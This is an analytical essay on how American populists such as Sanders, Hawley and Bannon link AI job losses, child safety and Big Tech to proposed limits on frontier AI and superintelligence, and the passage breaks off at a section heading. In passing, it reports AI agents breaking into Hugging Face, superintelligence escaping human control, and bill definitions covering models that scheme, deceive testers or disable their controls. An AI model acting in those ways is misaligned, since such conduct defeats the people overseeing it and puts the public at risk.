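# American populists against superintelligence: jobs, children, Big Tech and limits on frontier AI

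## What populists are joining together, and what would count as a limit on frontier AI

Since 2023, some American politicians and commentators on both the left and the right have begun to warn that technology companies, which they already criticized for other reasons, may build AI that humans cannot control. They usually raise this alongside concerns about lost jobs, children attached to chatbots and rising electricity bills. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, did so on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026. He listed threats to employment, privacy, children and democratic institutions, and said that AI smarter than humans could escape their control and threaten their existence (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He called this last danger his greatest concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’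 in Senate speech*.

A speech of this kind leaves open which of its aims will govern the legislation, and Sanders himself has proposed different bills in response to much the same list of concerns. His Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, starts with jobs and moves on to AI companions, which 72% of American teenagers told a Common Sense Media poll they had used. It then covers privacy, deepfakes, electricity and, last, human extinction. The op-ed proposes a moratorium on new data centers, while in the December speech he asked for a law that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence. A halt on construction and a ban on a kind of AI restrict different things, and they could end on different terms. Details like these determine whether combining the complaints brings binding limits on the most advanced AI nearer, or makes such limits serve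 or wait on other goals.

### Superintelligence and the fear of losing control

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking, but each bill sets its own threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers systems that exceed those abilities across most domains. Under the summary's wider definition, AI that only equals people would also be illegal.

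Frontier AI is a broader and more immediate category than superintelligence. It covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Because the most capable models keep changing, a law needs some way to identify them. One candidate is the amount of computing used to train a model, which regulators can count, though it only indirectly measures what the model can do.

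Much of the alarm is about speed. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. If each generation designs a more capable successor, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and people have less time to learn how one system behaves before the next arrives. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, had already argued in 1993 that machines more intelligent than humans would set off a cascade of technological change, and he expected people to be able to build one by 2030, as Salon recounts in *Summoning the demon* (2025).

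A further claim is that people could lose control of AI. Developers train AI models on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behavior line by line, so they cannot simply look up what a model will pursue once it can act on its own. People can correct or switch off a system weaker than they are, but one that plans better than they do might evade the attempt. In his op-ed, Sanders quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who says that researchers still do not know how to make sure the machines will not turn against us.

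In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that can act on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times describes the incident in *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. The break-in is evidence that developers can lose track of what their systems do, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent system would do. President Trump has called the larger warnings a "hoax".

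### Populism, left and right

Scholars disagree about what populism is, and some doubt that the word refers to anything definite. The political scientists Cas Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser, in *Populism*, call it a "thin-centered ideology". Its adherents divide society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and hold that politics should express the people's general will. This division is moral, and the University of Oslo's definition of populism contrasts it with socialism's division of groups by economic position. The ideology is thin because it contains little about how to run an economy or regulate an industry, so populists borrow those ideas from a fuller ideology such as socialism or nationalism.

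Few politicians call themselves populists, and their opponents often use the word as an insult. As a description, it fits any politician or commentator who sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite. In the AI debate, that elite is mainly technology companies and their owners.

Other definitions of populism would change how one reads a warning about superintelligence. Some scholars treat populism as a strategy by which a leader gathers direct support from followers, and others as a political style. Under either definition, a senator who talks about extinction is mainly mobilizing an audience. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's definition leaves open whether the senator is sincere, which is an advantage because outsiders can read a bill but cannot verify a senator's sincerity.

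Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's book also offers a good explanation of why people with different complaints about AI join together. They credit the Argentinian theorist Ernesto Laclau with the insight that "the people" is vague enough for a populist to connect groups with separate demands and direct them against a common enemy. A laid-off programmer, the mother of a boy who confides in a chatbot and a researcher who fears extinction may agree on little except which companies to blame. That can be enough to hold a coalition together, but it doesn't settle whose demand the bill will meet first.

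The journalist John Judis draws the usual distinction between left-wing and right-wing populists. Left-wing populists unite the middle and bottom of society against the top; his examples include Sanders's opposition to the billionaire class. Right-wing populists also attack an elite, but they accuse it of coddling a third group, such as immigrants. Political Research Associates (2017), which studies the American right, quotes his terms for the left and right forms, "dyadic" and "triadic". Schroeder (2020) also distinguishes the two by whom each counts among the people.

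The scheme fits some figures in the AI debate better than others. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, attacks both the companies and a foreign group inside them. In September 2026 he called for labs to expel all Chinese nationals, as WKAR reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, can sound thoroughly dyadic when he talks about what companies do to consumers. The borrowed ideology probably matters more than the label. If populists take their enemy from populism and their program from socialism or nationalism, two of them can share an alarm about superintelligence and still want incompatible laws.

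### Sanders, Hawley and Bannon

Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. He speaks for working families, and his main grievance is that a handful of billionaires will take the gains from AI while workers bear the losses. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he lists the "strong safeguards" he would require before data center construction resumed, including a shorter workweek with no loss of pay, a guaranteed standard of living and protection for children's emotional well-being. He also takes up the complaints of towns near the sites, writing in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that a single center in Abilene, Texas, will use as much electricity as 750,000 homes.

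Hawley represents Missouri and chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)* (Robert Kuttner, 2026) describes a hearing he held in August 2026 on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use AI and personal data to estimate what each customer will pay. Hawley accused the companies of "spying on people, ripping them off, and taking away jobs", and his lead witness came from a progressive think tank. He presents himself as a defender of "blue-collar workers in my state" (Womenz Mag, *MAGA Allies warn Trump’s AI Expansion raises ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ fears*). He objects mainly to the power of large technology companies over workers and families.

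Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, now holds no office. He hosts "War Room", a podcast with a following in Trump's MAGA movement. Like Sanders, he warns of lost jobs, but he also objects to AI on religious and nationalist grounds. In an episode that Salon quotes, he said that the people building AI want eternal life, money and power, and that they reject the beliefs of the "Judeo-Christian West". He wants the United States to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital. Since he cannot introduce bills, we have to judge his priorities by what he asks of politicians who can.

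### Frontier limits and present-harm measures

A frontier limit is a binding rule that restricts the development or release of frontier AI because of what it can do. Bans, pauses and required approvals qualify, but a company's voluntary promise does not. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is an example. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would stop work on systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new federal department is fully staffed and has set safety rules.

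A present-harm measure is a rule aimed at harm already occurring. One example is the GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Katie Britt co-sponsors. According to Mint's *Why Bernie Sanders is targeting ‘richest people in the world’*, the act would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose repeatedly that they are not human, and make companies criminally liable if their systems encourage underage users to harm themselves. Electricity bills need a different kind of rule, which might only determine who pays for a new power line.

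A company could obey the GUARD Act and still train a model of any power, as long as it kept AI companions away from children. The pause would not stop it from offering a fourteen-year-old a companion it had already released. A politician who supports one kind of rule therefore does not necessarily support the other.

Data center moratoriums are harder to classify, and whether one counts as a limit on frontier AI depends on the particular bill. A long moratorium could slow frontier AI considerably, because developers need data centers. But it would block construction regardless of what the models in the building could do, and many supporters are concerned about water and electricity.

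### Three checks on a bill

Speeches are a poor guide to priorities because a speaker can list many dangers without committing to act on any of them. Better evidence comes from what a bill's operative clauses restrict, what would lift the restriction, and what the sponsor pushes for when a vote or deal is near.

A bill's operative clauses create duties, prohibitions and penalties, while its title, findings and statement of purpose are not binding. A bill that begins by warning of human extinction may therefore only require an agency to write a study. The useful details are who must stop doing what, above which threshold, and who can punish violations.

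The lifting condition is what must happen before a pause or moratorium ends. It may be a date, an official's certification, a passed safety test or the creation of some benefit for workers. If the condition is unrelated to the danger, development can resume with the danger unchanged. The two sides can also argue for years over whether a vague condition has been met.

How sponsors act when a bill nears a vote or a deal shows what they will give up. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That is better evidence of their priorities than a speech. But sponsors sometimes drop a provision they care about because they lack the votes for it, and a bill may never reach negotiations if its opponents control the calendar.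 House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, rejects a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, according to WKAR.

To illustrate the checks, suppose a senator proposes a Workers First AI Act. The senator warns in its findings that superintelligence could end human life. The bill's main clause bars any company from training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until Congress has created a $50 billion fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

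The operative clause is a real restriction on frontier AI. It specifies an activity and a threshold, and it would stop the largest training runs in the country. But companies could still release models they had already trained, and could train new ones just below the threshold. If the senator chose that threshold to catch models with dangerous abilities, the clause is a frontier limit, but if the senator chose it to identify the companies most able to pay, the clause looks more like a way to raise money, even though it would halt the same training runs.

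As soon as Congress creates the fund, every company may resume training, including on systems designed to improve themselves, without anyone having to show that people could control the result. As a safety measure, the bill only delays training. The delay might last three months, or Congress could argue over $50 billion for a decade, in which case a jobs bill would hold back frontier AI for longer than many safety bills would. Such a long delay would be an accident of budget politics, and a safety advocate could not plan on it.

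Suppose the bill nears a vote and the companies offer to pay for the fund if the senator drops the pause. A senator who accepts was using the pause to get the fund. One who refuses may want the pause for its own sake or may be holding out for a bigger fund. An opposite offer helps to show which. If party leaders propose to pass the pause with a safety test instead of the fund, a senator who mainly fears superintelligence has strong reason to agree. A senator who rejects that offer too has put the jobs fund ahead of the limit.

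Even then the jobs aim might have helped. Unions that would ignore a bill about superintelligence might campaign for this one, and their support could bring it closer to passing than a pause with no jobs aim. Judging that would require comparing the votes each version could win. The senator could also improve the bill by adding a sentence that requires an independent body to certify, before training resumes, that the developer can keep the new model under control. The bill would keep the fund and might keep the unions' support, but paying for the fund would no longer be enough to end the pause.

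## 2023 to July 2025: grievances against Big Tech and the defeat of a ban on state AI laws

Hawley, Sanders and Bannon each brought an older grievance to AI. Hawley had spent years fighting social media companies, Sanders wanted workers to share the gains from automation, and Bannon believed that technologists were trying to replace God's creation. Of the three, only Hawley had a legislative plan for the most capable models before 2025, and he presented it mainly as consumer protection.

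### Hawley's right to sue and the 2023 framework

Hawley entered the Senate in 2019 intending to take on the large technology companies, and his usual remedy was to let people sue them. He proposed this for children's online safety before he proposed it for AI, according to The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley’s solution to concerns about artificial intelligence* (2023). One obstacle was Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post. In June 2023 he and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would remove that protection from companies in cases about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

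The two senators held a hearing that July with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Blumenthal opened by talking about human extinction and a machine that resists being turned off, and he called job losses another nightmare. Hawley's opening statement, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his four priorities. He said "the true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations control AI and behave like governments. The witnesses also warned of a different danger, that the companies could lose control of the AI.

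The witnesses wanted safety tests before release, and a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. A pause had less support, and one participant quoted in the *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk* said, "I don't think it's gonna happen."

Hawley and Blumenthal announced their framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. The one-page text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal contains these provisions:

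- Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit them, and would also track AI's effects on employment.
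- The oversight body and private citizens could take companies to court over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not cover AI. It would also prohibit non-consensual explicit deepfakes, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.
- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
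- Developers would disclose their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers access to data. Users would learn when they were dealing with an AI system, providers would watermark deepfakes, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents.
- Companies that use AI for high-risk decisions would have to notify the people affected and offer human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

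The licensing provision comes close to a frontier limit, since developers of the most capable models would need permission to operate. But the framework bases the license on the programs a company maintains, and doesn't specify whether the oversight body could refuse a license because a model had failed a test. It also doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. When Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing three months earlier, his stated purpose was "to protect consumers and promote transparency", according to his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023).

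At a hearing four days after the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licenses for advanced models, while Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Blumenthal admitted that the framework did not deal directly with mass unemployment, according to the hearing record in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025).

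Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the licensing plan. That December, Hawley took the Section 230 bill to the Senate floor. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*. The choice of bill fits Hawley's long preference for lawsuits, but it is only weak evidence that he cared less about licensing, because a short liability bill suits that procedure better than a bill creating a new federal agency.

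### Sanders on who gains from automation

Sanders saw AI as the latest in a long line of labor-saving machines. He complained that American workers had become far more productive since the 1940s without getting a shorter week or a fair share of the money. In March 2024 he introduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years and forbid employers from cutting pay to offset the change. He applied the same reasoning to AI on Joe Rogan's podcast in June 2025, saying that when the technology makes a worker more productive, the employer should shorten the week instead of firing the worker.

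This argument is about distribution. It is not a reason to restrict what a model can do, because a more capable system would in principle free more hours to share out. To justify stopping the development of such a system, Sanders also needed the premise that workers would never receive those hours or that nobody could control the system.

### Bannon, Allen and transhumanism

Bannon objected to the purpose of the technology. On "War Room" he campaigned against transhumanism, which the writer Joe Allen defines in The Blaze's *The cyborg future is coming* as the quest "to use science and technology to go beyond the human". Bannon was already saying that "the technocratic elite" wanted eternal life when the program was still called "War Room: Pandemic". Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, a hostile account from a liberal watchdog, criticizes him for presenting the historian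 Yuval Harari's speculations as accomplished fact.

Allen studied religion and cognitive science at Boston University and worked as a rigger at arena concerts. He told the podcast Hearts of Oak that Bannon contacted him after Allen wrote about the transhumanist hope of uploading the mind to a computer. He became the program's transhumanism editor, and Bannon wrote the foreword to his 2023 book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen called transhumanism "essentially a religious worldview" in The Blaze's *There's an insidious movement sweeping across the globe*. Someone who opposes AI as a rival religion has little reason to accept it once it passes a safety test.

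Elon Musk was a favorite target. Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!* describes two broadcasts in which Allen likened him to a Trojan horse, a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots inside. The magazine's own objections to Musk include both an automated workforce and a god-like AI that threatens humanity, so this part of the right already feared job losses and superintelligence together.

By June 2025 Bannon was calling Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, horsemen of the apocalypse, and demanding that someone stop them. Allen told Salon that he took the horsemen as a figure of speech, but thought Bannon was speaking much more literally when he called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. Bannon also had a worldly motive, since he was competing with Musk for influence over Trump and urging the president to nationalize Musk's company SpaceX.

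The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different doubt in the same article, saying that much of the industry's talk about superintelligence is marketing that helps the companies raise money and gain status. If Acemoglu is right, Bannon was repeating marketing from the men he wanted to stop.

### The ban moves from the House to the Senate

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, a margin that *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) called "razor-thin". The ban was a form of preemption, though supporters described it as a moratorium. It would have halted the enforcement of state AI laws while AI development continued.

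The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), published by the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the ban, reproduces the House text. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to adopt, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A state therefore could not have enforced a licensing law for frontier models that fined companies for violations, but it might have been able to enforce one that made unlicensed training a crime.

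Supporters of the ban wanted one national market. Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno told Fortune (2025), "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the ban would keep states from strangling AI with European-style regulation. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending.

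Senate procedure forced Republicans to change the ban. They were using reconciliation, which allows a budget bill to pass by simple majority, and the Byrd rule keeps provisions out of such bills if their effect on the budget is only incidental. On 5 June, Cruz's committee replaced the flat ban with a condition on federal money. The new text added $500 million to a broadband program called BEAD, and states would have to pause their AI rules to be eligible, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

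How much money a state could lose was disputed until the end. BEAD had already committed $42.45 billion to the states, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) found language that would let the Commerce Department take grants back from states that broke the condition. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted the provision in late June after the committee specified that it would not put the whole sum at risk. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, insisted that it still did. A state could give up its share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but few could afford to lose their share of the $42 billion.

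### The Blackburn and Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and on child sexual abuse material. Over the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt generally applicable laws on subjects such as child online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

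The Institute for Law and AI warned that the burden test would invite lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, but Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the ban, thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on Monday 30 June, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as Reason reported.

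She then offered an amendment to delete the provision, with Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey. The Senate adopted it at about 4:30 the next morning by 99 votes to 1. Hawley and Sanders both voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. Hawley had planned to strip out the AI language himself, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025).

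The ban was less unpopular among senators than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete it a day after he seemed to have a deal. Once Blackburn left the deal, Republicans who had been willing to accept the ban probably had nothing to gain by defending it. Trump signed the budget bill without the ban on 4 July.

### The opponents' reasons

A count of the main reasons that ten opponents gave in public offers a rough picture of the coalition. Eight of them defended the states' power to make or enforce their own laws. They included Blackburn, Cantwell and the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul, who wanted states to be free to experiment. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill before she objected to this part of it, called the ban a violation of states' rights. The other four came from outside Congress:

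- Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Heritage Foundation
- J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen
- the privacy group EPIC
- the writer of an op-ed for the conservative outlet The Blaze

Blackburn, Markey and Cochrane were the only three of the ten to mention children. Only Blackburn mentioned artists or creators, and only Cochrane mentioned workers, in the title of *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*. None of the ten made catastrophic risk a main reason. Greene came closest when she wrote on X in June that no one knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous.

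Resentment of Big Tech cut across these categories. Branch, Blackburn, Markey and the tenth opponent, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, all used the phrase "Big Tech". "This is how you take on big tech!" Sanders wrote after the vote, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Laclau's account of populism would predict such a common enemy.

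Ten statements are a small sample, and the reasons people give in public are partly tactical. An opponent who privately feared a catastrophe had good reason to talk about children and federalism when Republican votes were at stake. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans also valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing internet grants.

### A power preserved, but no frontier limit

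Blackburn's amendment only deleted a section of the budget bill. It did not require any developer to stop, test or disclose anything. States could still pass limits on frontier AI and enforce them with civil penalties. This mattered a good deal because Congress had no frontier limit of its own, and the House text would have closed the states' main route to one for a decade. The protection was incomplete, because a later Congress could attempt another ban, and Trump moved against state AI laws by executive order in December 2025.

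Populist anger at Big Tech helped keep that route open, but the result could easily have been different. For about a day, Blackburn accepted the compromise, which was meant to spare state laws on children and artists. It had no comparable exemption for laws aimed at frontier models, so a state that took the money would have had to suspend any such law for five years. She withdrew because she doubted that the deal protected children and creators. If Cruz had offered wording she trusted, she might have kept supporting the pause, and limits on frontier models would have been delayed.

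Majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (56%) worried that AI regulation would not go far enough, according to a Pew survey cited by Salon. The survey question was about regulation in general, and Hawley's next bill dealt with copyright. On 21 July he and Blumenthal proposed letting writers and artists sue companies that had trained AI on their work without permission, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025).

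## September to December 2025: superintelligence enters populist bills and speeches

On 4 September 2025, six weeks after the copyright bill, Hawley gave his fullest account yet of his objections to AI in a speech at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering of the nationalist right. He attacked transhumanism, which Bannon and Allen had been criticizing on "War Room" for years. Hawley traced the idea to Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took the words "a few of us" as a sign that transhumanism excludes most people. He argued that people who want to leave the body behind have no place for farmers and construction workers, who make their living through physical work.

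Hawley mentioned superintelligence once in the speech, among the things he said technologists were racing to build in the hope of living forever in the cloud. He feared that AI would put millions of people out of work and make its owners more powerful than ever, ending in a "caste system" with genetically modified humans at the top. He did not warn that superintelligence might escape human control.

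His proposals followed from that fear. He said most jobs should be reserved for humans, and only humans should drive trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also said people should own their data and be able to sue companies that take it, and companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine. He called protecting children "our lodestar" for guardrails. He addressed the most capable models in one sentence, saying the government should inspect "all of these frontier AI systems" to understand what the companies plan to build and deploy. The excerpts his office published in *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025) cover jobs and children but omit that sentence.

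The speech set Hawley against his own party's president. On the same day, Trump was sitting beside Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, down the street, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Some conservatives thought Hawley had focused on the wrong issue. A writer in The American Conservative called transhumanism "a fringe notion" that conservatives imagined to be more important than it was. Even if that is right, it does little to weaken the case for the proposals, because a trucker who loses his job to a machine has the same complaint whether or not its designer believes in transhumanism.

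Later that month Hawley held a hearing with bereaved parents. The parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son into suicide, and Megan Garcia made a similar allegation against the company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reports that when the families returned in April 2026, Garcia told senators that the chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and the other family said that their son had started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it.

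Child safety has a large advantage over superintelligence as an issue in hearings, because the parents could name a product, a company and a child, and nobody who warns about superintelligence can. The cases also had little to do with how powerful the models were, since a chatbot far behind the frontier can still harm a lonely teenager.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would set up the inspections Hawley had asked for. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the House version of the later Sanders and Casar bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it. If developers learned to build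 equally capable models with less computing, those models could fall below the threshold before Congress approved a new definition.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and give the Secretary whatever the program needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that are needed to run a copy of the model). These duties would apply as soon as a company took steps to begin a training run.

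No one could release a covered model, even as open source, without meeting them. Each day of violation would cost at least $1 million, and the bill sets no maximum.

This bar on release is the closest the bill comes to a frontier limit, but it depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on what the tests find. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it had identified, but would have no power to forbid the release. A company could still sell a model that had deceived its testers and tried to disable the controls on it, provided the company had taken part in the program and supplied everything the Secretary requested.

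The bill could be read more strictly, because it does not define what it means to participate. A determined Secretary might insist that a company has not participated until the tests are complete. That would delay releases, though companies could point out that the program only has to "offer" testing.

The bar does not apply to a company's own use of a model, because to "deploy" a system means to give someone outside the company access to it. Recursive self-improvement would probably happen inside the laboratory, where a developer could use an unreleased model to work on its successor. The developer would still have to give the department information about both models, so officials might at least know what was happening.

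Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provided no new money and gave the department no authority to regulate developers. It still called the information requirement and the fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That prediction seems too strong, because the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department might struggle to test such complex software without extra funds.

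### Superintelligence in the bill's definitions

The tests would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. The definition also covers older concerns of Hawley's, such as a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

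Testers can give a model a chance to lie and see whether it does, but they can't measure the erosion of a labor market that way, because it depends on what thousands of employers do with the model. The definition of loss of control is very broad, since it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when a user with operator access asked for 500.

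The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easy to modify to have:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

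The third condition makes danger part of the definition. A system that outperformed people at everything but could not alter itself would not qualify, however much power it gave its owner. This is a surprisingly technical distinction for a politician whose main complaint is concentrated power.

The definition affects only what the department would tell Congress, and no clause prohibits such a system. Officials would assess whether AI might reach superintelligence and draw up options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization".

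The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill's enactment and update it every year. In the plan, the Secretary would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether oversight needed a new agency or more money.

The new bill described loss of control well and at length, but it dropped the licensing requirement in the senators' 2023 framework and made licensing something the Energy Department might recommend. The stated reason was to base regulation on test results, which is sensible if there is time to gather them. If superintelligence arrived within the year, there would be no law to prevent the loss of control that the bill described.

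### The GUARD Act and the layoff-reporting bill

Hawley then introduced two measures on present harms, whose operative clauses in some respects go further than the frontier bill's. He announced the GUARD Act on 28 October with parents beside him (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The act's ban on AI companions for minors would apply whether or not a company had cooperated with the government.

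The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints the original bill alongside the version the Judiciary Committee approved. The original required age checks for users of nearly all chatbots. EFF, a digital rights group, called this an "age-gating mandate" and warned of surveillance and censorship. The committee limited the checks to companions, which it redefined as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for example by showing persistent affection or posing as a character. It also dropped the requirement for a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human, but raised the maximum fine for each criminal offense from $100,000 to $250,000.

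The committee approved the amended bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), and two House members introduced a companion bill the same day. Despite the unanimous vote, Cruz said the bill needed more work and had introduced a rival version built around parent-managed accounts. ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules, argued in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the ban would deprive minors of useful tutors and coaches. The full Senate had not voted by late June.

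The other measure, which Hawley introduced with the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner on 5 November, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on how AI had affected their workforces. It would impose no restrictions on AI. According to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026), they would count the workers they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and the vacancies they had left unfilled. The Labor Department would publish the results and could later extend the requirement to some private companies by rule, according to Workplace Privacy Report.

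Hawley justified the bill by saying experts expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20% within five years, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). The reports would help test that forecast, but they would depend on employers' own judgment of why they had cut a job. A company might blame AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it to escape bad publicity.

The GUARD Act appears to be the only one of the three bills that a committee has approved. The frontier bill was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action after that. The layoff bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025).

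The committee assignments may explain much of the difference. The frontier bill, with its testing program, went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired and which took no action on it. The GUARD Act, with its ban on companions for children, went to Judiciary, where Hawley chaired a subcommittee. Cruz also sat on Judiciary and voted for the GUARD Act there.

Hawley had put the two subjects in separate bills, so senators could vote for one without taking a position on the other. The parents' testimony helped the GUARD Act but did not obviously help the testing program. It is less clear that the GUARD Act held the frontier bill back. Cruz might have ignored that bill anyway, and Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

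A bill's focus on child safety did not guarantee it a floor vote either. Rand Paul blocked a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, shortly before the Senate left for the 2026 midterm campaign, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. He objected that it would push platforms to restrict lawful speech.

### The Sanders study and its 97 million jobs

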